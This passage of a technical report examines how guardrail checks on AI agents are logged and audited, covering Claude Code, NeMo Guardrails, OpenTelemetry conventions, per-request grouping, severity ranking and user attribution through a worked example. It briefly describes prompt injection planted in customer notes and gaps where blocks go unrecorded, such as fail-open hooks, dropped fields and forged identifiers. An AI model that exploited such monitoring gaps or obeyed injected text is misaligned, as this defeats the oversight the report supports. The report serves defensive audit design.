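Claude Code omits the verdict field if a fixed permission rule decided the call or if the software approved the call without running the classifier. A missing verdict is therefore normal, and the investigator has to check the field that records the source of the decision. This often doesn't help much, because the value "config" covers project settings, personal rules, company policy and the classifier, among other things. Anthropic states that no field in the record identifies the permission rule or setting that blocked a call.

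Claude Code briefly exported a second kind of record with more of this detail, including a reason code and the settings file each rule came from. Anthropic later withdrew it, and versions 2.1.312 and later don't send it. The remaining records show that the software refused a call, but not always which check was responsible. A company that wants to know which of its rules hinders people's work would have to work it out from the call and the settings in force at the time.

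### Spans in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA library that developers can build into their applications, records its checks as spans, which are timed entries in a trace. NVIDIA's *Span Reference* describes a tree with the request at the top, a span for each guardrail that ran (NVIDIA calls these "rails") below it, and each rail's actions and any language model calls below that. Every span has a start and an end, so it shows how long that step took. The span for a model call also includes the name of the model used.

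The library has two engines. The default engine keeps its own log while it works and builds these spans from it after the request has finished, so a crash halfway through could leave no spans for checks that had already finished. A newer, experimental engine called IORails creates the spans during the request.

In IORails, the engine sets the field "rail.stop" to "true" in a guardrail's span when the guardrail blocks the request, and leaves the field out when the guardrail passes. A check that crashed might also have no "rail.stop", so an investigator has to make sure that the span has no error before treating it as a pass. Recording an explicit "allow" or "block" would be safer, because a missing value would be obvious. With "rail.stop", if another program dropped the field while copying the spans, every block would look like a pass.

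A missing span is even harder to interpret. IORails gives developers two ways to run the guardrails without calling the main model, and the synchronous one produces no spans, so an application that used it would check every message but have no trace of the checks.

IORails records a guardrail's reason for blocking only if the developer has turned on message content capture, which is off by default because messages may be sensitive. A company therefore can't record the reasons without also capturing messages. A fixed code, such as Docker's, would avoid this problem, because "personal data found" reveals far less than a sentence about the text. The guardrail spans also have no listed fields for the guardrail's version or for observe mode, so a developer would have to record these separately.

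### The proposal for a common format

These systems use different names for the same things. A redaction is "sanitize" in Databricks, "mutated" in TrueFoundry and "modify" in Google's Model Armor. A company that uses several products has to match up these names before it can count, for example, how many items its guardrails redacted last month.

The monitoring project OpenTelemetry publishes shared names for the fields in traces and logs. In December 2025, a draft proposal, pull request 3233, suggested a standard operation for guardrail checks called "apply_guardrail". The project's conventions for generative AI have since moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the conventions still had the status "Development", with no official release, as of 21 August. The older registry, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, lists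 nine standard operations, such as "chat" and "execute_tool", but not "apply_guardrail". That list may be out of date, since the registry now sends readers to the new repository, so the omission isn't conclusive.

Some companies already record guardrail checks, but they use different names. Google Cloud names Model Armor's spans "apply_guardrail" and includes fields for the content checked, the decision, its code and reason, and the policy, though it warns that the field names may change. Microsoft's library has very similar fields and places each guardrail span beneath the operation it protects, such as a tool call. The security company Mend uses the operation name "guardrail.check", and NVIDIA uses "guardrails" for the request as a whole. All of these choices comply with OpenTelemetry's rules, which permit custom names where no standard one applies.

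For now, a search for "apply_guardrail" across a company's logs would find the checks by Model Armor but miss those by Mend and NeMo Guardrails. The company can translate every product's values into one set of outcomes, but it should also keep the original values, because Cowork's "no_verdict" and "unavailable" would both become "error", and an engineer repairing the classifier would need to know which one Cowork recorded.

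## Grouping the checks made during one request

Suppose 200 employees each give an agent 30 requests a day, and each request triggers seven evaluations, as Maria Ortiz's did. The guardrails then produce 200 × 30 × 7 = 42,000 evaluation records a day. If each request also has three tool calls, their attempt and result records add another 36,000. A compliance officer reading this log chronologically would find Maria's seven evaluations scattered among those of everyone else using an agent at 14:02.

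Grouping the evaluations by request leaves 200 × 30 = 6,000 rows, one for each instruction. At ten seconds a row, reading them would take almost 17 hours, compared with about 117 hours for 42,000 separate records. That is still more than anyone will read in a day, so the officer has to search or filter, but each result now includes all the evaluations for one instruction. A search of the ungrouped log for blocks would find evaluation 5 but not the email that went out moments later.

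### The grouping algorithm

Grouping depends on an identifier that all the records of a request share. It takes five steps:

1. When an instruction arrives, the harness creates a new identifier, such as R-2071, and records the instruction under it.
2. The harness passes the identifier to every tool call, guardrail and sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work). Each of them copies it into its own records.
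3. The log viewer collects all the records with the same identifier.
4. The viewer sorts them by time, using a sequence number to order records with the same time.
5. The viewer shows one row for the request, with the time, user, agent, headline outcome and number of checks. Clicking on the row opens the full list.

The harness has to do the first two steps while the agent is working. If it doesn't, an investigator can only guess from times and names which records belong together, and the guess will often be wrong when one person has two requests running at once. The other three steps can run whenever someone opens the log, so a company that kept all its records can regroup them later in a new way.

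The row should never replace the records beneath it. A company loses detail when software combines checks before recording them, as Claude Code does with hooks, which are a user's own checks. Several hooks may examine the same tool call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes one record when they have all finished, with the number that succeeded, blocked the call or failed. If one of three hooks blocked a call, an investigator could see from this record that there was one block, but not which hook was responsible.

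### Maria's request as one row

In a grouped view, Maria's seven evaluations become a single row.

| Time | User | Agent | Headline outcome | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026, 14:02 | Maria Ortiz | Support agent 14 | Block | 7 |

The row's headline outcome comes from the most severe evaluation, and its user is the person whose instruction started the request. The row doesn't show that the second email was sent successfully, but a reader who opens the row will find the send in the result record for the third tool call.

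An unusual number of checks can also point to a problem. If requests to email a customer usually involve about seven checks and one involves only two, either the agent handled the request in an unusual way or some of the records are missing.

### Tool calls, requests and sessions

A company can also group its records by tool call or by session. The table below uses the same 200 employees and assumes that each person's 30 requests fall into five sessions.

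| Unit | Rows a day | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 18,000 | Was this action allowed, and did it take effect? |
| Request | 6,000 | What did the agent do in response to this instruction? |
| Session | 1,000 | How did the work develop over several instructions? |

Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier, "tool_use_id", which appears in the records of both the permission decision and the result. It also passes the identifier to hooks, so a company whose hooks keep their own log can match that log to Claude Code's records. Grouping records by tool call is right for a question about one payment or one email, but it would leave evaluation 1 out of Maria's request, because that evaluation examined her message before there was any tool call.

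Claude Code and Cowork label the events from each request with an identifier called "prompt.id". Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says its purpose is to let a company reconstruct everything the agent did in response to one input. Searching for one value returns the user's prompt and the model calls and tool results that followed. Claude Code also logs a prompt when it starts a turn on its own, so the log can contain more prompts than people entered.

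Claude Code also has a confusingly named field, "request_id", which identifies a single call to the model. The model would have run four times during Maria's request, once for each of the three tool calls and once for the final answer, so grouping by "request_id" would split her request into four.

GitLab, a platform for developing software, groups events by session. GitLab's *Audit AI events* describes a list, still in beta, in which each row shows a session's agent type, project, number of events and start time. Selecting a row opens the session's events in chronological order. A manager can filter the list by the person who started a session, but the list has no column for that person or for the outcome. The list works well for finding out which agents ran in a project last week, but the manager would have to open the sessions to find those in which something went wrong.

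Adding a headline outcome to each session would be of limited use. Suppose 2% of requests contain a block. If the blocks are independent, a session of 40 requests has a 55% chance of containing at least one, so more than half of sessions that long would have the headline "block". A request is a better unit for finding trouble because only 2% of requests would have that headline.

Sessions are still necessary for some investigations. The suspicious text in the customer's record remained in the conversation after Maria's request ended. If the agent acted on it two requests later, the row for that later request would contain the harmful action but not the text that prompted it. An investigator would need to see both requests together. For this purpose, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes a field for a conversation identifier. Honeycomb, which sells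 monitoring software, requires such an identifier to group an agent's activity into conversations.

Where a session begins and ends depends on the product. In Claude Code, clearing the conversation creates a new session identifier even though the program keeps running, while resuming an old session keeps the old identifier. For cloud sessions, Anthropic advises companies to group by a different field. A safe design stores the tool call, request and session identifiers in every record, so that an investigator can start with one email and widen the search.

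### Rows and alerts

A grouped log has fewer rows, but its readers won't necessarily catch more problems. GitLab reports no test of this in its description of its session view. A company could test it by planting known violations in a copy of its log and timing how long reviewers take to find them with and without grouping.

Security teams have a related problem, often called alert fatigue, when they receive more warnings than they can investigate. Audit logs are only partly comparable, because an alert needs an immediate response, while most rows in an audit log go unread until someone complains, and an unread row uses little besides storage.

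If a company sends an alert for every blocked evaluation, an agent that tries a forbidden address five times would cause five alerts about one problem. Sending at most one alert per request would avoid that repetition, but it would not prevent hundreds of alerts from a guardrail that blocks harmless work in hundreds of separate requests. Companies that use Claude Code have to choose between these approaches themselves, because it exports only the individual events and leaves alerting to the company's own monitoring software.

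### Traces and spans

Debugging traces group records in much the same way, even when several services share the work. Each step in a trace is recorded as a span with three identifiers: one for the trace, one for the span itself and one for its parent, the step that caused it. The trace identifier serves the same purpose as R-2071, and the parent identifiers link the spans into a tree instead of a flat list.

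Maria's request would look like this:

- Request R-2071
  - Evaluation 1, on Maria's message: allow
  - Call 1, read the customer's record
    - Evaluation 2, access rule: allow
    - Evaluation 3, prompt-injection check: flag (observe mode)
  - Call 2, send to a personal address
    - Evaluation 4, personal-data check: redact
    - Evaluation 5, recipient rule: block
  - Call 3, send to the address on file
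    - Evaluation 6, personal-data check: allow
    - Evaluation 7, recipient rule: allow

The tree shows that the block applied to call 2 and that call 3 passed both of its checks. In a list sorted only by time, a reader would have to work this out from the details of each record.

When a step calls another service over the web, it can send the trace identifier and its own span identifier in a standard header called "traceparent". The other service then creates its spans under the caller's span. Claude Code can use this header to link its records to those of the model's servers and of tools that run elsewhere.

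Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta and off by default, starts a new tree of spans for each prompt. Each tool call has two child spans, one for the wait for permission and one for running the tool. If a payment took 40 minutes, an investigator could see whether the payment system was slow or a manager was slow to approve it.

A sub-agent's spans appear under the tool call that started it. Without tracing, a company can rebuild much of the same tree from two fields in Claude Code's events, the sub-agent's identifier and its parent's. The parent field identifies the agent that started the sub-agent or most recently resumed it. If a different agent later resumed the sub-agent, an investigator would have to look at the earliest events to find the agent that started it.

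### OpenTelemetry's move away from one event per message

An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* treated each message to or from a model as a separate event. It defined five kinds of event, for system instructions, user messages, the model's messages, tool messages and the model's final choice. Software exported these events separately from the span for their model call.

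Version 1.37 replaced them with three aggregated fields, one each for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, by the database company Greptime, software can put these fields either on the span or in a single event for the whole model call. Greptime attributes the change to long conversations, which produced many small events that were hard to search and match up.

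The contributor who proposed the change, lmolkova (2025), gave a somewhat different explanation in *Capture GenAI prompts and completions as events or attributes*. lmolkova wrote that about nine months after the separate events were introduced, specialist monitoring tools such as Arize, Traceloop and Langtrace still hadn't adopted them. These tools stored and displayed messages with the spans, and their makers had no plans to separate the two. Another contributor to the discussion had added support for the events to two trace viewers and found that users had to navigate more for no benefit. The two explanations are compatible, but lmolkova's is better evidence of why the project acted because it comes from the proposal itself.

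The change doesn't justify merging guardrail records too, because they pass the test that lmolkova proposed for a separate event. Such an event should have a meaningful time of its own and be useful without the span. A guardrail evaluation finishes at a particular moment, and a compliance officer may want to count last month's blocks without opening a trace. A message in a prompt fails the test because it has no time apart from that of the model call.

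Aggregation also makes data easier to lose, which matters more in an audit than in debugging. Monitoring software often cuts off fields above a certain length. One participant in the discussion pointed out that cutting a long structured field can make all of it unreadable, while cutting several short fields leaves most of them intact. A company that keeps the text of prompts for audits could store it separately and put a link on the span, which lmolkova regarded as the likely long-term solution.

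Separate events also help when a guardrail runs as its own service. A service can't edit a span that another service created, but it can write an event that refers to that span. A guardrail service could therefore link its outcome to the agent's tool call without access to the agent's records.

### Lost identifiers

A group is complete only if every service passes the identifier on. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Greptime, the agent and the MCP server used to produce separate traces with nothing to link them. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP in version 1.39, but the traces are linked only when both the agent and the server pass the identifiers on.

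Default settings can also break the connection. Claude Code doesn't send the "traceparent" header if a company routes its model traffic through its own proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. The same default stops Claude Code from passing the trace identifiers to the commands it runs. A company that uses a proxy, perhaps to run guardrails, has to turn this feature on.

Sometimes the identifiers are recorded in a form that is hard to use. In Drupal, a system for building websites, each conversation, agent run and parent agent has an identifier. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* explains that the only way to extract these identifiers is to search a list of free-form tags for their prefixes. A log viewer that groups records by a standard field would be unable to group these.

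Storage can lose fields as well. If a company sets a low limit on the number of fields in each of Claude Code's permission records, the identifiers of the parent agent and the sub-agent are dropped first. Some databases interpret the dot in "prompt.id" to mean that "id" belongs inside an object called "prompt". They may then lose the text of the user's prompt, which is in a field also called "prompt". Anthropic added a second copy of the text under another name to avoid this.

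The opposite problem is double counting. If one library records an agent's tool calls and another records its MCP traffic, the same call could appear twice. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions have the second library add its details to the existing span. If products don't follow the conventions, a row with twice the usual number of checks may contain duplicates.

A log viewer should show records without an identifier in a separate row marked "ungrouped". If it left them out, a blocked action could be missing from the view even though its record was still in the log.

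### Late records and background work

Records don't always reach the log in the order the events happened. Claude Code, for example, can hold records from its start-up and export them later. Suppose the record of evaluation 5 arrived ten minutes after the others. Until then, Maria's row would show six checks and the headline "redact", and anyone filtering for blocks would miss her request.

The harness can prevent this by writing a closing record for each request that includes the expected number of records. The viewer would mark the row as incomplete until all the records had arrived, then work out the headline again.

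Some work continues after the agent has answered. Anthropic defines "prompt.id" as linking a prompt to all the events that follow until the next prompt. Taken literally, this would group the later events of a long background task under the user's next prompt. If Maria had started a background search and then asked about another customer, part of the search would appear in the wrong row. The sub-agent's identifier could help an investigator match those events to the original request, but it would be better for background work to keep the identifier of the request that started it.

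Claude Code's traces follow this rule in at least one case. When a hook postpones a tool call and the call runs after the user resumes the session, its spans join the trace of the earlier turn. Companies can also choose to record tool output in their traces, but if Claude Code moves a web search to the background to let the user's next message through, it doesn't record the result that arrives later. An investigator would see the search but not the text it returned, which might contain a prompt injection.

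### Sequence numbers that restart

Cowork numbers its events so that readers can put them in order. A session may stop between prompts because the task is idle or the app restarts. According to Anthropic, when the session resumes, it keeps its identifier but the sequence numbers start over.

Suppose a Cowork session reached event 57 before lunch, and its sequence numbers restarted when it resumed afterwards. Sorting by sequence number alone would mix the first afternoon events with the morning's, and an approval given in the afternoon could seem to come before a morning payment. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the sequence number only for events with the same time. The restart affects the order of events within a session more than within a request, because Cowork sessions stop between prompts.

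Timestamps from different machines can also be misleading. If the clock on a guardrail's server is half a second behind, its check may appear to have happened before the tool call it examined. The parent identifiers in a trace are more reliable because they record which step caused which, regardless of the clocks.

### Sampling and forged identifiers

Sampling damages grouped records more than the sampling rate suggests. If a system drops 10% of records at random, a request with seven evaluations has a 48% chance of keeping all of them (0.9^7). More than half the rows for such requests would have the wrong number of checks, and some would have the wrong headline.

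Keeping or dropping whole traces avoids these damaged rows but loses entire requests. If the system chooses which traces to keep when they begin, it also can't favour blocked requests, because no guardrail has run yet. For the span that records an agent's creation, OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, model, and server address and port as the fields that matter for sampling. None of these would help a system pick out the requests an auditor will want.

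An identifier from outside the harness can also be false. If the support application let each user's browser set the request and session identifiers, an employee could reuse R-2071 and mix their records into Maria's. They could also change the session identifier at each step of an attack, so that the steps were never grouped together.

Identifiers can also be wrong by accident. When used interactively, Claude Code ignores any trace identifier already in its environment, because it could be left over from an unrelated automated job. When another program runs Claude Code, Claude Code accepts that program's identifier so that the two sets of records can be linked. This is useful if the company controls the calling program. For requests from anywhere else, the harness should create its own identifier and store the one it received in a separate field.

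## Ranking outcomes by severity

Maria Ortiz's seven evaluations had four different outcomes, but her row in the grouped log has room for only one. The log viewer can rank the possible outcomes by severity and show the most severe one that occurred.

### The severity order and the maximum rule

The ranking below measures how far a guardrail held an item back.

| Rank | Outcome | What happens to the item |
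|---|---|---|
| 0 | Allow | Continues unchanged |
| 1 | Flag | Continues unchanged, with a warning in the log |
| 2 | Redact | Continues with part of the content removed |
| 3 | Approval required | Waits for a person to decide |
| 4 | Block | Stops |

A request's headline outcome is the highest rank among its evaluations. If s₁ to sₙ are the ranks of its n evaluations, the headline H is:

H = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

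Maria's evaluations have the ranks 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 0 and 0, so H is 4 and the headline is "block".

The numbers only put the outcomes in order. A block isn't twice as severe as a redaction, so an average of the ranks would mean nothing. Maria's ranks average 1, so averaging would give her request the headline "flag" and hide the block.

Companies could reasonably order the middle of the scale differently. A redaction changes a message without asking anyone, so some might rank it as more severe than a request for approval. Either order works if every row uses the same one.

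A company also has to work out what each product's terms mean before ranking them. TrueFoundry uses "flag" on one of its charts for input that a guardrail blocked. A viewer that ranked outcomes by that label would give those blocks a rank of 1.

A request with no evaluations has no maximum severity. The viewer should label it "not checked", because "allow" would imply that a guardrail had examined it.

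### Why a maximum suits a log

Log records can arrive late, out of order or twice, but none of these changes the final maximum. If the record of evaluation 5 arrived twice, Maria's headline would still be "block", whereas a count of blocks would rise from one to two. A headline based on the last record to arrive could be "allow", "flag", "redact" or "block", depending on the order.

A late record can raise the headline but never lower it, so "block" is final as soon as it appears, while "allow" may change until all the records have arrived. The viewer can store the highest rank so far for each request and compare each new record with it. It can combine groups of records in the same way. For example, if the highest rank is 1 among the main agent's evaluations and 2 among a sub-agent's, the headline for the whole request is 2.

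The drawback is that a mistaken block stays in the headline permanently. If a compliance officer decides the recipient rule wrongly blocked Maria's first email, that conclusion should go in a separate field, such as "reviewed: false alarm".

### The headline and the final effect

"Block" is the correct headline for Maria's request, but a reader could easily think the customer received nothing. The row also needs to show the final effect, which is what had actually happened by the end of the request.

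| Time | User | Agent | Headline outcome | Final effect | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026, 14:02 | Maria Ortiz | Support agent 14 | Block | Email sent to the address on file | 7 |

The viewer has to take the final effect from the result records of the tool calls, because the evaluations contain only the guardrails' decisions. For example, if every guardrail allows a payment but the bank's server is down, the headline is "allow" and the final effect is "no payment made".

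The field for final effects should list every change the agent made to another system, not just the most severe one, because an agent may send an email and make a payment in the same request. If a tool call has an attempt record but no result, its entry should be "unknown".

### Intervention, danger and result

The headline shows how strongly a guardrail intervened, which may have little to do with how dangerous its finding was. The table compares Maria's request with two other invented requests.

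| Request | Intervention | Danger | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misspells a customer's email domain as "exmaple.com" | Block | Low | No email sent |
| The agent emails 4,000 customers' bank details to a supplier | Flag | Critical | Email sent |
| Maria's request | Block | Unclear until someone finds out where the personal address came from | Email sent to the address on file |

If a compliance officer sorts these requests by headline, the spelling mistake appears above the data leak, because the company had set the guardrail that detected the leak to flag problems without blocking them.

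Microsoft's *content filter severity levels* describes a scale that measures only how dangerous content is. The scale grades hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. Customers use these levels to configure their guardrails, so a "medium" finding could lead to a block at one company and no action at another. Microsoft's format for individual findings also has a required field for the severity of the risk and a separate, optional field for the resulting decision.

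The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for security events, has separate fields for the action a control took, the level of risk and the confidence in the rule that produced the finding. Tenzir's *security control*, a documentation page from a company that makes software for processing security data, lists four main actions: allowed, denied, observed and modified. A "disposition" field gives more detail, with values such as "blocked", "quarantined" and "error".

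In this format, the record of the leaked bank details could have the action "observed", the disposition "alert" and the risk level "critical". An officer could then search for critical findings that no control had stopped, which a single severity scale doesn't allow. But the disposition describes only what happened at one control, so a company would still need to add the final effect of the whole request.

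### Combining decisions in order to act

Access-control software had to resolve conflicting rules long before AI agents did. It must combine several decisions into one before an action can go ahead.

The standards organisation OASIS publishes XACML, a language for writing access rules. Version 3.0 became a standard in January 2013, according to OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0*. A 2024 draft of version 4.0 defines several methods for combining conflicting rules. The table applies four of these methods to Maria's first email, which the personal-data check permitted after a redaction and the recipient rule denied.

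| Method | How it works | Result for the first email |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | A single deny is enough to refuse | Refused |
| Permit-overrides | A single permit is enough to allow | Sent to the personal address |
| First-applicable | The first rule in the list that applies decides | Sent if the personal-data check comes first in the list |
| Deny-unless-permit | Allows if any rule permits, and otherwise refuses | Sent to the personal address |

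Only deny-overrides lets each guardrail stop an action regardless of the other guardrails' results. A company that wants every check to be able to block a tool call should therefore use it for tool calls.

Cloud services follow a similar rule. According to AWS's *Evaluation logic*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud platform, an explicit deny overrides any allow, regardless of the order in which the software evaluates the policies. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* describes a weaker kind of denial, which applies when no policy either denies or allows the request. A single allow overrides this implicit denial. In a log, both kinds should rank as blocks, because the software refused the request in both cases. The reason field can record which kind it was.

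When hooks, the user's own checks, disagree about a tool call, Claude Code applies the decision that ranks highest. As of October 2026, Anthropic gives the order, from strongest to weakest, as deny, defer, ask, allow. "Defer" postpones the call, and "ask" shows the user a permission prompt. The hooks for a tool call run in parallel, so a rule based on which finished first could give different results for identical calls. A hook that finishes without a decision does not count as an allow, and the call goes through the normal permission process.

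Claude Code's order doesn't include redaction because a hook can change a tool's input separately from its decision. In XACML, a change is also an addition to a decision. A rule can permit an action and attach an "obligation", an instruction that the enforcing software should carry out. A company that converts such records for its own log has to check both the decision and any change. If a hook allowed a call but removed an account number from it, the outcome should be "redact".

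### Summarising decisions in order to read

Deny-overrides and the headline rule both pick the most restrictive decision, but they should cover different sets of evaluations. A harness deciding whether to run a tool call should combine only the evaluations that apply to that call. If it used the most restrictive decision in the whole request, the block on Maria's first email would also have stopped her second, which broke no rule. The log viewer can safely use the whole request because no action depends on the result.

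The two tasks also need different amounts of evidence. Under OASIS's deny-overrides procedure, the software can stop at the first deny, since no other rule could change the result. That is enough to decide on the call, but the log then lacks the outcomes of the remaining checks, as when Databricks blocks a request before its redacting guardrail has run.

### Where to place errors

An error has no natural place on the severity scale because the guardrail never reached a decision. If the harness fails closed, it stops the item, so the error should rank the same as a block but have a different label. If the harness fails open, the item goes ahead unchecked, and the correct outcome could have been any that the guardrail can return.

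XACML records this uncertainty with separate error values for a rule that could only have denied, one that could only have permitted and one that could have done either. Suppose the recipient rule can only deny, and it crashes while the personal-data check permits the email. Under deny-overrides, the combined result is the error value for "could have been either". Neither rule returned that value, so deny-overrides isn't simply taking the maximum of the two results, but the order of the rules still doesn't affect the outcome.

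An audit log can use the same idea. If a check fails open, the row should keep the headline from the other evaluations and add a warning such as "1 check failed; could have blocked". Someone searching for possible violations would then find the request without mistaking it for one a guardrail had stopped. If the log has only one field, it is safer to rank the error as the most severe outcome the guardrail could have produced.

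Claude Code shows why the record of an error should also include the setting that determines whether errors block the call. A hook that crashes or times out before a tool call normally lets the call continue to the usual permission process. In version 2.1.295 and later, users can set certain hooks to block the call instead. Anthropic also warns that a hook must return exit code 2 to block an action. Exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems, normally counts as an error that doesn't stop the action. A hook meant to refuse a call could therefore appear in the log as an error while the call went ahead.

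### Where to place observe-mode blocks and approvals

A block in observe mode should rank no higher than a flag, because the guardrail didn't stop anything. If the recipient rule had been in observe mode during Maria's request, the redaction would have been the most severe intervention and the headline would have been "redact". That headline is less severe than "block", but the outcome would have been worse because the account summary would have gone to the personal address.

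For this reason, the row should also show the most severe outcome if the company had enforced every guardrail. In this version of Maria's request, the headline would be "redact" and the second field would be "would have blocked". An officer looking for harm should check rows marked "would have blocked" before the enforced blocks, because nothing stopped the actions in them.

Approvals are difficult to rank because their status changes. When a manager approves a payment, the headline should remain "approval required", and the final effect should record the approval and the payment. Lowering the headline to "allow" would break the rule that headlines only rise, and it would hide the fact that the payment needed a person's decision. If the manager refuses, the headline should rise to "block". If nobody answers, the headline should remain "approval required" and the final effect should be "no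 payment made".

An approval alone doesn't show that the action took place. Docker re-evaluates a request to use a tool after the user approves it, but doesn't retry a network connection that it blocked while waiting for approval. If a user approves a request but Docker can't apply the approval, the recorded decision is "deny". The viewer should therefore take the final effect from the record of the action itself.

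### Severity scales in other logs

Conventional logs have severity scales, but higher numbers mean more severe events on some scales and less severe events on others. Syslog, a long-established standard for system messages, runs from 0 for an emergency to 7 for debugging details. OpenTelemetry uses the numbers 1 to 24, with higher numbers for more severe events. Its library for the programming language PHP converts a syslog emergency from 0 to 22 and a debugging message from 7 to 5.

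Syslog gives lower numbers to more severe messages, so if a company took the maximum of the original numbers, a group containing an emergency and a debugging message would have the headline "debug". The company has to convert the numbers first. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* makes this possible by requiring an unambiguous way to translate existing log formats into its own.

These scales also rate how serious a fault in the software is, rather than a guardrail's outcome. The PHP library's example of an event that needs immediate action is a website that has gone down completely. A guardrail that blocks an email is working as intended, so an engineer might reasonably log the block as "info", which is 9 on OpenTelemetry's scale. If the guardrail crashed and blocked nothing, the engineer might log an "error", which is 17. A compliance officer who sorted the log by these numbers would see the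 crash first and might never reach the block.

OCSF is designed for security events, but its severity and risk scales give the same numbers different meanings. Tenzir's *detection finding* starts its severity scale with 0 for unknown, 1 for informational and 2 for low. Tenzir's list of fields for security controls includes a separate risk level, in which 0 means informational, 1 low and 4 critical. The number 99 means "other", for levels that don't match a standard one.

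Taking a plain maximum would rank an event of unknown severity below a harmless one, and a risk level of 99 above a critical risk. The viewer should leave both special values out of the calculation and show beside the result that some levels are missing.

### How false alarms add up

A maximum is sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong outcome is enough to change the headline. Suppose a request is clean, meaning that every guardrail should allow it. If each of its n evaluations has a probability p of wrongly firing, and the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong headline is:

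1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1%, the chance of a wrong headline is 6.8% for a clean request with seven evaluations, as many as Maria's had, and 18.2% for one with 20. A company with 6,000 clean requests a day would have about 408 wrong headlines a day if each request had seven evaluations, and about 1,093 if each had 20.

Real violations may be much rarer than this. If 30 of the 6,000 requests contained one, and the guardrails caught all 30, the other 5,970 requests would produce about 406 wrong headlines at seven evaluations each. Only about 7% of the rows with a headline above "allow" would then contain a real violation, so the officer would have to open around 15 rows to find each one.

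For wrong headlines to affect at most 1% of clean requests, each evaluation can wrongly fire only about 0.14% of the time with seven evaluations per request, or 0.05% with 20. A team adding a guardrail should therefore consider both the guardrail's error rate and how many wrong headlines it will add to the log.

The assumption of independence is unlikely to hold exactly. Maria's personal-data check examined two similar drafts, and whatever caused an error on the first might well have caused one on the second. With seven evaluations, the rate of wrong headlines could be as low as 1%, if all the errors fell on the same requests, or as high as 7%, if no two errors fell on the same request. The error rate will also vary between guardrails. A rule that compares an address with a list should make fewer mistakes than a classifier that classifies text by its meaning.

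Even with accurate guardrails, long requests will tend to have more severe headline outcomes because they have more evaluations. An employee who gives an agent complicated work may therefore appear to cause more trouble than a colleague who asks short questions. A manager comparing them should use the share of evaluations that fired, or compare requests of similar length.

### Counts, scores and assets at risk

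A row could show how many evaluations had each outcome instead of showing only the most severe outcome. Maria's row would show "4 allow, 1 flag, 1 redact, 1 block". A reader could still see the most severe outcome at once, and could also distinguish an agent that tried a forbidden address once from one that tried it five times. However, counts are harder to sort, and duplicate records inflate them unless the viewer removes repeats of the same record number. The counts fit best beside the headline, where they take up little space.

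Another option is to give each outcome a weight and add the weights up. With 1 for a flag, 3 for a redaction, 5 for a required approval and 10 for a block, Maria's request would score 14. A long request with 15 minor flags would score 15 and rank above it. Different weights would produce different rankings. A score is also harder to explain to an employee or a regulator than "a guardrail blocked one of the agent's actions". A company could use scores to decide which rows to review first, but it would need to test the weights against past incidents.

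Ranking requests by the asset at risk comes closest to what an officer usually wants to know. An unapproved change to the payroll database would appear above an unapproved change to the canteen menu, even if the guardrails flagged the payroll change and blocked the menu change. The company would need to label its databases, files and tools by sensitivity and keep the labels up to date. New systems are the most likely to lack a label, so the viewer should treat an unlabelled asset as sensitive until someone assesses it.

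## Tracing an action to a named user

The row for request R-2071 has "Maria Ortiz" in its user column, but the agent accessed the customer database and the mail server for her through a service account, an account assigned to software. Whether those systems' logs include her name depends on what the harness sent them.

### From sign-in to log entry

Identity reaches the logs in four steps:

1. Maria signs in to the support application. This is authentication, in which she proves that an account is hers, for example with a password and a code from her phone.
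2. The harness receives a credential for each tool. This may be an API key, which is a long secret string that software sends with every call, or a token, which is a piece of data that an identity server issues and usually signs.
3. The harness calls the mail server and presents the credential. The mail server checks it and decides whether to accept the call.
4. The sign-in server, the harness and the mail server each write a record.

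The mail server can identify the caller only from the credential and any other information the harness sends. For Maria's request, the three logs would contain different names.

| Log | Identity in the record |
|---|---|
| Sign-in server | Maria Ortiz |
| Harness | Maria Ortiz as initiator; the support agent's service account |
| Mail server | The support agent's service account |

Someone investigating a complaint about an email may start with the mail server's log, find only the service account, and need the harness's log to identify Maria. Matching the entries in the two logs is easy if the harness sent the request number with the call and the mail server recorded it. Otherwise, the investigator has to guess from their times.

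### Where the name is lost

If five agents and two engineers call a tool with the same API key, the tool's log will show the same identity for all seven. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, points out that anyone who obtains a static key can make calls with it, so the key doesn't prove who the caller is.

A service account shows which agent acted, but not who was using it. If 200 employees use the support agent, any of them could have prompted an email that the mail server logs under the agent's account. Agents that run on an employee's own computer often use the employee's login, so the log shows the employee's name whether the employee or the agent ran the command.

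In a scheduled run, nobody signs in when the agent starts work, so there is no name to pass on.

In a chat channel, several people can instruct the same agent. Suppose Maria asks for a summary of a customer's account, and Tom replies, "Send it to this address." Tom's reply starts a new request with him as the initiator, so the record of the email contains his name but not Maria's, although she chose the customer. The harness should record the authenticated sender of every message so that an investigator reading the whole session can see what each person contributed.

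Names also disappear when one agent starts another. Many systems infer the calling agent from its client registration, the entry a developer creates when connecting an application to the sign-in server. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that several agents may share one registration, in which case it doesn't identify the one that acted.

### Why the name must come from authentication

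A wrong name can do more harm than a missing one, because it sends the investigator to an innocent person. Suppose the email tool had a "requested by" field for the model to fill in. The model would usually write "Maria Ortiz", but it might confuse her with a colleague mentioned in the conversation. An attacker could also write "this request comes from the finance director" in the customer's notes, and the model might copy that into the field.

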